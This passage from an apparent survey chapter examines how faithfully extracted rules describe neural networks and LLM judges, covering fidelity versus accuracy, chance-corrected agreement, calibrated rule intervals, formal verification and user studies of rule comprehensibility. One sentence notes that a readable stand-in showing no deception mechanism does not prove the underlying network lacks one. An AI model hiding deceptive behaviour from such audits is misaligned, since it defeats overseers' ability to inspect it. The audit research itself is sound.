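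In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for judging medical answers. A model that follows a criterion should reverse its verdict when the criterion is reversed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, did so for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. A second small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although people checked them. Stronger models may do much better, but the result shows that putting a rule in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model applies it.

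In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with more specific rules, which largely determined the verdicts. Their judges graded security reports with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. Three Claude models passed 96% to 100% of correct reports with a hand-written checklist, but only 0% to 4% with one that another model had generated. The generated questions often required content that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on fixing a problem. Without a checklist, the same models passed all the correct reports but also 75% to 100% of those that had missed a finding.

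### Changing the reader

If several readers apply the same rules and get the same outputs, the rules probably determine those outputs. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, switching models changed the checklist results by only a few percentage points. However, all three models came from one company, so they may share interpretations that other readers don't. The choice of model mattered much more when the rules were vaguer. When the models rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, they passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of correct reports.

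Findeis and colleagues gave one constitution for the flipped AlpacaEval choices to models from two companies. GPT-4o, which belongs to the model family that produced the constitution, matched 70% of the choices, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku matched 59% and 60%. All three matched far more choices with the constitution than without it, so its content helped models from both companies, but about ten points of the agreement depended on which model applied it.

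Clifford and colleagues compared six models' votes on single principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same response 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to real differences in interpretation, but repeated runs of the same model agreed only 81% of the time, so most of the disagreement would remain if a single model applied the principles. A test of several models needs repeated runs of each one to distinguish randomness from differences between models.

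Agreement between readers is limited evidence. Roy and colleagues warn that judges can agree on a flawed interpretation. Readers would also agree if they all ignored the rules and shared the same idea of harm, so comparing readers is useful only together with a test that removes or changes the rules.

### People as readers

Fidelity measured with a program may not apply to a person who reads GloVE's rules. Gajcin et al. recruited 18 colleagues and gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Each participant predicted the judge's verdict on ten prompts from XSTest, a dataset designed to reveal when models wrongly treat harmless requests as harmful.

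Participants given GloVE's rules answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those given GELPE's. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about two answers out of 90, and it was not statistically significant. Guessing would give about 50%, and no group worked without rules, so the study can't show that either set helped. GloVE received higher satisfaction ratings on every question, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). With several ratings, one such result could easily arise by chance.

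Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules, but errors in the rules may also have limited participants' accuracy. On XSTest, GloVE's fidelity was 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for LlamaGuard, so even someone who applied the rules exactly as the program did would have mispredicted Granite Guardian on about one prompt in four and LlamaGuard on two in five.

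## Fidelity and what it leaves out

A fidelity score measures how often rules match a model, but not whether they should match it. That depends on whether the rules are meant to replace the model or explain it, and these aims conflict wherever the model makes a mistake.

### Copying or correcting a mistake

In 1995, along with their taxonomy, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that rules from different training runs classify the test cases in the same way. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued against using all four at once, because fidelity and accuracy can pull in opposite directions:

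1. Take a case for which the network gives the wrong answer.
2. If the rules copy this answer, they gain fidelity and lose accuracy.
3. If the rules give the true answer, they gain accuracy and lose fidelity.
4. Rules for a network that makes mistakes therefore can't score 100% on both.

In the ten-patient example, the rule for smokers over 60 copies the network's mistake about patient 3. Adding an exception for this patient would raise the rule's accuracy from 7/10 to 8/10 but lower its fidelity from 9/10 to 8/10.

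Zhou had run into the problem with an earlier extraction algorithm. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another gave the reverse, and the usual criteria couldn't settle which was better. Zhou's solution is to separate two goals:

- Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims at a readable classifier that will replace the network. Accuracy matters and fidelity doesn't, because the network is only a tool for building the rules.
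- Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims at understanding the network. Fidelity matters and accuracy doesn't. It is even undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because they then fail to show how it actually works.

Towell and Shavlik's early rules were more accurate than the networks they came from, which is a success if the rules are meant to be accurate but a failure if they are meant to reproduce the networks' behavior.

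Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, restates the argument and finds "no coherent halfway point" between the goals. Bewley also extends the argument to agents, such as driving programs, whose actions can't be checked against a list of correct ones. In one experiment, Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to copy driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on over 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes, so the tree that best describes a program may not be the best one to drive the car.

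*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), which concerns models made of many decision trees, uses Zhou's distinction to classify extraction methods and places related work under the first goal. But the confusion persists in Trieu and Son, who describe the accuracy of their rules as "demonstrating high fidelity", although accuracy alone cannot demonstrate fidelity.

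The dilemma arises only where the network is wrong. The network is right about patient 6 and the rule is wrong, so correcting the rule there would improve both scores.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

When there are two classes, fidelity and the network's accuracy set limits on the accuracy of the rules. Let F be the fidelity, A the network's accuracy, and d the share of cases in which the rules are right and the network is wrong. The rules and the network disagree in a share 1 − F of cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. The network alone is therefore right in a share 1 − F − d. To get the accuracy of the rules, start from A, subtract the cases that only the network gets right, and add those that only the rules get right:

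accuracy of the rules = A − (1 − F − d) + d = F + A − 1 + 2d

The smallest possible d is zero (as long as F + A is at least 1). The largest is the smaller of 1 − F, the share of disagreements, and 1 − A, the share of network errors. Substituting these values gives

F + A − 1 ≤ accuracy of the rules ≤ 1 − |F − A|

For Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, F is 94.1% and A is 84.5%, so the accuracy of the extracted tree must lie between 78.6% and 90.4%. They measured 81.8%. The equation then gives d = 1.6%. Here is the same calculation for all four of their domains:

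| Domain | Possible accuracy of tree | Measured accuracy | Only network right | Only tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 78.6–90.4% | 81.8% | 4.30% | 1.60% |
| Promoters | 76.3–95.1% | 87.6% | 8.65% | 5.65% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 86.5–98.3% | 91.4% | 5.15% | 2.45% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 88.1–96.3% | 90.8% | 2.75% | 1.35% |

In every domain, the network was right in most of its disagreements with the tree. A better tree could have gained both fidelity and accuracy in those cases, so Zhou's dilemma accounts for less than half of the lost fidelity.

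The limits also hold for more than two classes, but the rules and the network can then give different answers that are both wrong. The two accuracies and the fidelity therefore no longer determine the last two columns.

### When the output is a number

For models that predict a number, R² can measure both fidelity and accuracy. It is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, and a perfect match gives 1. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the network's outputs. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 with those outputs but only 0.67 with the true costs. The network reached 0.87 on the true costs. A linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78, so it is a better choice than the surrogate for anyone who wants a simple formula for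 predicting costs.

A surrogate can predict the true cost badly because its errors can add to the network's. A surrogate with an R² of 0.92 against the network typically differs from it by √0.08 = 0.28 standard deviations, and the network typically misses the true cost by √0.13 = 0.36 standard deviations. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the true costs, the combined error can reach 0.64 standard deviations, which corresponds to an R² of 0.59.

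Still, 0.67 is surprisingly low. If both linear models were fitted and tested by least squares on the same cases, a gap of 0.11 between them would mean that most of the network's error followed a linear pattern, which training normally removes. Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for this dataset, so the result shows that a faithful surrogate can predict poorly, but not that it usually does.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in this range and in the top tenth of incomes, but the surrogate was less accurate than the network in the middle range (typical error 0.72 against 0.52) and more accurate in the top tenth (0.84 against 0.93). In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29, so a single figure for all incomes would not have shown where the surrogate described the network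 poorly.

### Rare answers and small groups

As GloVE's tests on purely harmful requests showed, high fidelity means little if nearly all the answers are the same. If a network labels 5% of patients "high risk", the rule "everyone is low risk" has a fidelity of 95%. One correction is to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (F − E) / (1 − E)

where E is the agreement one would expect if the rules and the network gave their answers independently, each in its usual proportions. Here E is also 0.95, so κ is 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a κ of at least 0.8 before it calls a surrogate faithful.

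Such lopsided networks do occur. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a network to predict whether law students pass the bar exam. When they made it predict success at nearly equal rates for different racial groups, over 99% of its predictions were "pass". A rule that predicts "pass" for every student would have had a fidelity above 99%.

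Average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity for one group of people. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted global surrogates, including small decision trees, to models trained on four datasets. The largest gaps were for ordinary networks trained on the bar exam data, where fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 11.5 percentage points below average with a tree and 13.5 points with another type of surrogate. On the other three datasets, the gap was at most 1.5 points. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and balancing the groups in the surrogate's training data did not reliably help.

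A rule set can hide a network's discrimination even when its fidelity is equal for every group. Suppose a network approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A rule set refuses ten of the approved applicants in A and approves ten of the refused ones in B. Its fidelity is 90% in both groups, but it approves 50 applicants in each, so the network's 20-point gap disappears from the explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap changes by the difference between the groups' average errors, where wrong approvals count as +1 and wrong refusals as −1. An auditor should therefore compare approval rates as well as fidelity.

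### Which inputs to test

A simplified model may match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then reduced part of each model's internal representation to a few dimensions, a common step in making networks readable. With only four dimensions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version often differed from it, so someone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, which would have led them to overestimate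 the original.

For an agent, the choice of inputs is harder because its actions affect what it encounters next. A surrogate driver that brakes slightly late soon faces situations the original would have avoided. Bewley distinguishes fidelity in situations the original encounters, situations the surrogate encounters when in control, and situations chosen for their importance. The first is the natural default for understanding the original, but someone who wants to know how it behaves in near-collisions should test those separately.

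### The same outputs for different reasons

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* calls this external fidelity. Internal fidelity concerns whether the surrogate reaches its outputs in a similar way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using eleven language models that answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, it compared how strongly each favoured "yes", then how much their answers shifted when one sentence at a time was deleted. On a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match, the median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the shifts. Models that agreed on an answer often depended on different sentences. None of these models was built to copy another, so the figures don't show how well extracted rules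 would do. The same deletion test works for rules, though.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their example, two features always have the same value in the data. A model is supposed to use the first feature and not the second, but it answers "yes" whenever the second is at least zero. The rule "IF the first feature is at least zero THEN yes" matches the model on all of this data but leaves out the feature the model uses. If the two features varied independently, with positive and negative values equally likely, the rule would match the model only half the time.

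Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations fool people. They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail time and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers built a model that did the reverse and was 83% accurate, and wrote three sets of rules to explain it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

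| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to come from a few answers. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model.

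An auditor with access to the model could expose the third explanation by changing only the race in some records and running the model again. The model's predictions would change for some people, but the rules' predictions would not. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a similar test that alters the inside of the model to catch surrogates that match it only because of parts they don't mention. The same problem affects safety audits. Barez and colleagues point out that finding no mechanism for deception in a readable stand-in for a network doesn't show that the network has none.

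### Probabilities behind the answers

As in the admissions example, rules for a Bayesian network can match all its answers but lose the probabilities behind them. The earlier rules for rain in the sprinkler network (IF the grass is wet AND the sprinkler is off THEN rain; otherwise no rain) have a fidelity of 1, but the default covers quite different probabilities:

| Grass | Sprinkler | How often this occurs | Network's probability of rain | Answer from the rules |
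|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | off | 36.9% | 1.00 | rain |
| wet | on | 27.8% | 0.32 | no rain |
| dry | off | 33.1% | 0.12 | no rain |
| dry | on | 2.2% | 0.04 | no rain |

Measuring the distance between probabilities reveals differences that counting matching answers misses. One simple measure is the average gap between the network's probability and the rules' probability, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If "no rain" means a probability of 0, the average gap is 13.1 percentage points. Changing the default to "rain has a probability of 0.21", the average over the last three rows, reduces the gap to 6.3 points. Using a separate probability for each row reduces it to zero. All three versions have perfect fidelity when one counts only the more probable answer.

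The two measures can rank rules in opposite orders. If the network gives rain a probability of 0.51, a rule that gives 0.49 is off by 2 percentage points but counts as a mismatch, while a rule that gives 0.99 is off by 48 points but counts as a match.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, is infinite if the rules give zero probability to something to which the network gives a positive probability. Using it would therefore rule out the original default, however rare the exception.

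### A fidelity estimate for every rule

Instead of one average, a rule set can come with a separate fidelity estimate for each rule. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a network on two thirds of the training cases.
2. Fit a decision tree to the network's answers for those cases.
3. Run the network on the remaining third and use its answers to calculate a fidelity interval for each leaf of the tree.

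The held-out third is needed because a tree fits the cases it learned from too well. The simplest version of the calculation adds an imaginary case to a rule's held-out cases, first as a mismatch and then as a match. If a rule matched the network in 19 of 19 cases, its interval runs from 19/20 to 20/20, or 0.95 to 1. If it matched in two of two, the interval runs from 0.67 to 1. Unlike an infinite confidence factor, the interval shows how little evidence there is. Johansson and colleagues use a refinement called Venn-Abers prediction, which can also pool leaves with similar estimates.

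They tried the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme involved in human metabolism. Two of the resulting rules show how useful the intervals are. LogP describes how readily a molecule dissolves in water, and CSP3 is the fraction of its carbon atoms with a certain type of bonding:

- IF LogP ≤ 1.2 THEN no blocking, with a fidelity of 0.961 to 1
- IF LogP > 2.5 AND CSP3 is above 0.47 and at most 0.56 THEN undecided, with an interval of 0.451 to 0.656

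A chemist can compare the first rule with what is known about the enzyme. The second is little better than chance, so the chemist knows not to look for a simple pattern there.

On 25 standard datasets, the fidelity estimates of uncalibrated trees were six percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high on the worst dataset. Calibrated estimates were 0.7 points too low on average. Holding back a third of the cases lowered the trees' average actual fidelity from 88.3% to 88.2%. For every dataset, the actual fidelity fell within the average interval.

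This last check covers whole datasets, so errors for individual rules could still cancel out. The intervals also assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones, and a rule with a fidelity of 0.95 may have all its exceptions in one small group. Still, the intervals help a user decide when to rely on the rules. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which readable rules handle some cases and another model handles the rest, and calibrated intervals are one way to choose the cases for the rules.

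### Checking a rule against every input

Testing cannot prove that a rule always holds, but a formal check can. Suppose the two switches in the staircase lamp network are sliders that can take any value from 0 to 1, and consider this rule:

IF a ≥ 0.8 AND b ≤ 0.1 THEN on

Under these conditions, a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.1. If the sum is at most 1, the second middle unit is zero and the score equals the sum, so it is at least 0.8. If the sum is above 1, the score is 2 − (a + b), which is at least 0.9. Both minimums exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the rule holds for infinitely many inputs. The rule "IF a ≥ 0.8 THEN on" fails because the score is 0 when both sliders are at 1.

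This check had to consider only two cases, with the second unit either zero or active. Each further unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that this kind of check is co-NP-complete for networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. A counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method can always quickly establish that there are none. The result covers rules with thresholds on single inputs, rules with weighted sums, and m-of-n rules. Deciding whether a set of such rules determines the output for every input is also co-NP-hard for all three types.

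Wurm writes that nobody seems to have tried to verify extracted rules before, but Craven and Shavlik mention that in 1995 Sebastian Thrun described a way to check m-of-n rules against a network.

Wurm also proves that no finite set of such rules can completely determine the numerical output of one of these networks, unless the output is constant. A slightly different function can always satisfy the same rule, such as "IF x is between 0 and 1 THEN the score is between 0 and 1". The proof depends on outputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't exclude complete rules for classes. NN2Rules, for instance, produces complete rules for small networks with categorical inputs.

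Formal checks of language models so far cover only parts of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved upper limits on how much single layers of GPT-2 can differ from their readable stand-ins, for all internal values within a region around a given sentence. Retraining one stand-in with such checks in mind lowered its limit by about 90%. Current verification programs can't handle the full model.

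A formal check also gives inputs that never occur the same weight as those that do. A rule about census records might fail only for a combination such as a twelve-year-old with a doctorate and still describe the network's outputs for real people well. When a check fails, the user can judge from the counterexample whether such a case could occur and, if it can't, exclude it and repeat the check.

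## Comprehensibility and its trade-off with fidelity

Even when a formal check establishes that a rule always holds, people still have to read and use it. Researchers usually judge how readable a rule set is by its size, because a program can count rules and conditions without asking anyone. But a set with fewer rules can have more conditions in each one. For the spam dataset, FidexGlo produced 289 rules with about 720 conditions in total, while the same team's older method needed only 90 rules and about 500 conditions. The older list is shorter overall, but each rule takes longer to check because it has about 5.6 conditions on average, compared with 2.5 for FidexGlo.

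Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define comprehensibility by what people can do. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Experiments also measure how long people take, and they use several tasks. Take the rule that smokers over 60 are at high risk and everyone else is at low risk. A reader could try to

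- predict the output for a 58-year-old smoker,
- check whether "high" is the correct output for that person, or
- work out whether a 71-year-old smoker's output would change if they stopped smoking.

An explanation may help with one task and not another. In the 124-person study of Bayesian networks, explanations helped people answer questions about the network's reasoning but did not help them work out the effect of a new finding.

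### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested business students on credit decisions. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions so that every case matches exactly one entry. Larger models made the students less accurate, slower and less confident. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models stop being useful in practice above some level of complexity.

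These students had never used any of the formats before, so experienced readers might rank them differently. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the link between size and performance was weaker in parts of the study, and that nobody recorded whether the students knew anything about credit.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only decision trees. They asked 69 students, data-mining experts and IT specialists 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The number of tests a reader had to follow to reach the answer affected speed more than the number of leaves did. When people had to classify a case, longer paths slowed them significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons. This makes sense because a reader classifying one case can ignore the rest of the tree.

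When people rated whole trees, however, the average rating correlated strongly with the number of leaves (0.97 across 11 trees). Someone who chooses a tree by asking people how readable it looks may therefore pick a smaller one that is no faster to use on a single case.

The task also changed how much experience mattered. Experts classified 99% of cases correctly, and students made about three times as many errors. When asked to discover something new about unusual cases, which requires scanning the whole tree, experts got 89% right and students 64%.

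Layout mattered as much as size. People compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they preferred a coloured diagram to plain text by 2.31 points, a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points, and meaningful names to random ones by 1.54 points. Many extraction programs print plain text, so better formatting could help their readers without reducing fidelity.

### How long each line takes

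Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how many seconds different kinds of complexity added to people's response times. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about which recipes or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants made predictions, checked recommendations, and worked out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

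The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand and varied one or two features at a time. Some rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Others contained up to five new concepts, each a combination of conditions that several lines share. A concept either had a name, with its definition on a separate line, or appeared in full in every line that used it. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

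| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item after THEN | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each input | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Going from two lines to ten cost 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five cost about 24. Repetition had no significant effect, although designers of rule learners often try to avoid it. After a correction for the number of tests, extra lines had a significant effect only for medicines. (The paper's text names recipes, but its p-values show the opposite.)

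Named concepts slowed people down, which counts against methods like xDNN(ASP) that keep a network's hidden units as intermediate conclusions. However, Lage and colleagues' rule sets had only four lines apart from the definitions. Naming the concepts could still be faster where writing everything out would produce thousands of rules.

Length had no significant effect on accuracy. This evidence is limited because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the analysis covered only the 367 people who had passed a practice round, which probably excluded anyone who couldn't follow the rules at all. The task mattered more than length. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth as high for questions about the effect of a change as for predictions.

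*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) studied a different kind of explanation, for programs that recommend things to groups of people, and also found that questions about a change were slow to answer. They took participants nearly two minutes, compared with about 50 seconds to predict a recommendation and under 40 seconds to spot an error. These times hardly differed between people who saw a text explanation, a graph or no explanation. Participants were also most accurate at spotting errors, but that task offered only two possible answers while the others offered at least four.

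### When people prefer longer rules

People may be able to apply a rule they don't find convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule plausible if a user is likely to accept it, and they question the common belief that shorter rules are more plausible. They showed 258 online workers pairs of machine-learned rules. The rules in each pair differed in length but mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally reliable. In one pair, both rules classified a mushroom as edible, one by its smell alone and the other by its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

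A positive correlation in this table means that people preferred longer rules:

| Topic | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms are statistically significant. There is no sign of a preference for short rules on any topic.

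Part of the preference may come from misreading "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, so some people may think an extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a quiz on this point. On the mushroom task, 44% of workers failed the quiz, compared with 13% for the original version. Among those who passed, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms and from 0.20 to about zero for cities. The failure rate is worrying in itself, since people must understand AND to apply a rule correctly.

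A third experiment also showed people how many films each rule covered and what share of them it got right. People then preferred rules that got a higher share right (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. Kliegr and colleagues had warned, based on general psychology, that readers may neglect sample size, and this result supports their warning with machine-learned rules.

Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review suggest that familiarity with the topic also affects how comprehensible people find a model. In one study, students found larger models more comprehensible on a topic they knew, but less so on one they didn't. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

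A more plausible rule can misrepresent how the model works. "IF it has a trunk THEN elephant" identifies elephants well enough, but a longer rule that adds grey skin, tusks and large ears describes them better. If every animal with a trunk also has the other features, both rules give the same outputs and so have the same fidelity. But the longer rule would mislead a reader if the model uses only the trunk.

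### The argument for a trade-off

The usual case that fidelity and comprehensibility conflict runs as follows:

1. The model computes a complex function.
2. Exact rules for a complex function are long.
3. People do not understand long rule sets.
4. Therefore, people do not understand exact rules for the model.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each of them holds only under certain conditions.

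A large network may compute a simple function, and that function may be simpler for some classes than for others. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, studied a network with two hidden layers of 100 units that sorts texts into four topics. They learned separate rules for each topic from the network's answers and measured fidelity with the F1 score. For texts about space, a single word was often enough, and F1 was 0.90. The rules for electronics and cryptography had to combine words, and F1 was only 0.75. One electronics rule has nine conditions, eight of which require a word to be absent, mainly to rule out other topics.

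The average F1 of 0.80 is probably optimistic, because Sushil and colleagues kept the best-scoring rules from many runs. The rules' conditions also record whether a word pushed the network towards its answer, so a reader needs the network to check them. Still, the difference between topics shows that a single overall figure for size or fidelity can hide how much easier some classes are to explain than others.

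### A majority vote

Even a simple function can need a long list of rules. Suppose a model answers "yes" when at least five of nine yes-no inputs are "yes". One unit of a neural network can compute this with nine equal weights. A naive Bayes network can do it too, if the odds start even, double with every "yes" and halve with every "no". But if rules can only join conditions with AND, each of the 126 possible groups of five inputs needs its own rule.

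One way to shorten the list is to take the majority of fewer inputs. If all 512 combinations of inputs are equally likely, the results are:

| Inputs used | Rules | Conditions in total | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 63.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 71.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 78.5% |
| 7 | 35 | 140 | 86.3% |
| 9 | 126 | 630 | 100% |

The list for seven inputs is wrong only if those inputs split four to three, which has a probability of 0.547, and both remaining inputs match the three, which then happens a quarter of the time. This gives 13.7% mismatches. Removing these mismatches takes another 91 rules and 490 conditions.

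This apparent trade-off disappears if the rules may contain m-of-n conditions. "IF at least 5 of the 9 inputs are yes THEN yes" is exact and fits on one line. A decision diagram, which can merge branches with the same counts of yes and no so far, needs 25 tests. The function is the same each time, so the length of the exact rules depends on the language they are written in.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs occur in practice. Suppose the nine inputs are symptoms, and each one independently affects 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The three rules that use only three symptoms then match the full majority vote for 97.2% of patients, up from 71.5%. Most patients have either nearly all the symptoms or hardly any, so a few symptoms are usually enough to determine the majority vote.

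### Parity

The parity function is true when an odd number of inputs are "yes", as in the lamp with eight switches. With ten inputs, 512 of the 1,024 combinations are odd, and each needs its own AND rule with ten conditions. Removing any condition from a rule makes it wrong for half the cases it covers, because changing a single input always changes the answer.

A partial list is therefore almost useless. Keeping 35 of the 512 rules, with "even" as the default, would match the model on only 53.4% of inputs, whereas 35 rules matched the majority vote on 86.3%. The parity of nine of the ten inputs would match the full function exactly half the time.

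Again, a different language makes the explanation shorter. The rule "IF an odd number of inputs are yes THEN odd" takes one line, and a decision diagram needs only 19 tests because it just has to track whether the number of yes inputs so far is odd or even.

With a richer language, the reader must understand a new kind of condition. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, a new concept took about as much time as five or six extra lines. If this applied to m-of-n conditions, replacing 126 rules with one condition would save the reader much more time than it added. Their concepts combined conditions with AND and OR, though, and people might find it easier or harder to count how many conditions hold. Real networks also rarely learn a function as simple as a majority vote. Towell and Shavlik, for example, had to leave half of their rules about promoters as weighted sums.

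### What readers can do with a long list

None of these experiments tested people on hundreds of rules, so the claim that nobody understands long rule sets rests partly on extrapolation. At roughly one second per line, answering a question using the 553-rule short list that NN2Rules produced for the income data would take about ten minutes, and using the full list of 12,802 rules would take about four hours. Few people would spend that long on one case, but a program could find the applicable rule at once, and the reader would then have to check only a few conditions, however long the list is.

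A search function helps less with questions about the whole model, such as whether it ever treats two groups differently. To answer these by reading, a person has to go through the entire list, and the students in Piltaver and colleagues' study already struggled to do this with trees of at most 11 leaves. Long lists are most a problem for these questions, which are the main use of global rules.

For predicting single outputs, one can estimate when a shorter but less faithful list is better. Let F be the fidelity of the rules and q the probability that a reader applies them correctly. If there are two classes and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the rules' mismatches, the reader predicts the model correctly with probability

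F × q + (1 − F) × (1 − q)

The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel out. The 35 majority rules have a fidelity of 0.863, so a reader who applies them correctly 98% of the time predicts the model's output correctly in 84.8% of cases. The exact list of 126 rules has a fidelity of 1, so it does better if the reader applies it correctly more than 84.8% of the time. A careful reader with enough time would probably manage that, but someone who has to answer within a minute might not.

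Short rules do not guarantee understanding either. People who used GloVE's rules predicted the judge's verdict only 60% of the time.

### Rewarding short rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) includes the trade-off in its search for rules. Unlike an older extraction method of the same name, it builds on EVOTER, a system that evolves rule sets directly from data. NeuroRule starts with 100 rule sets and changes and combines them over 200 generations, favouring those with high fidelity to the network.

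A second version of the program also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. It scores fidelity and brevity separately and gives priority to rule sets that no other candidate beats on one without doing worse on the other. The final population therefore ranges from short, rough rule sets to long, precise ones. The rules are executable because matching rules have weighted votes and a default covers all other cases.

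Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets. In the "80% split", they trained the network on the middle 80% of patients and kept those with extreme values for a separate test. These are the results for ordinary patients:

| Dataset | Conditions without reward | Conditions with reward | Accuracy without reward | Accuracy with reward | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
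| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 74.9% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% |

The reduction is large, and Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the trade-off between performance and explainability, but by performance they mean accuracy. Although the program rewards fidelity during the search, they don't report it. For diabetes, the accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from 47% to about 97%, both with and without the reward, so fidelity might have stayed the same, risen or fallen sharply when the conditions were removed.

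The breast cancer dataset is an exception. The network classified every ordinary test patient correctly, so a rule set's accuracy on those patients is also its fidelity. Fidelity was 94.7% with an average of either 38.6 or 1.5 conditions, so there was no visible trade-off over that range, although even the longer rule sets did not come close to 100%.

For breast cancer patients with extreme values, the network was right in 75.9% of cases and the short rules in 92.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues count this as a success, but the gap means that the rules disagree with the network in at least 16.6% of these cases, so they describe the network poorly for these patients.

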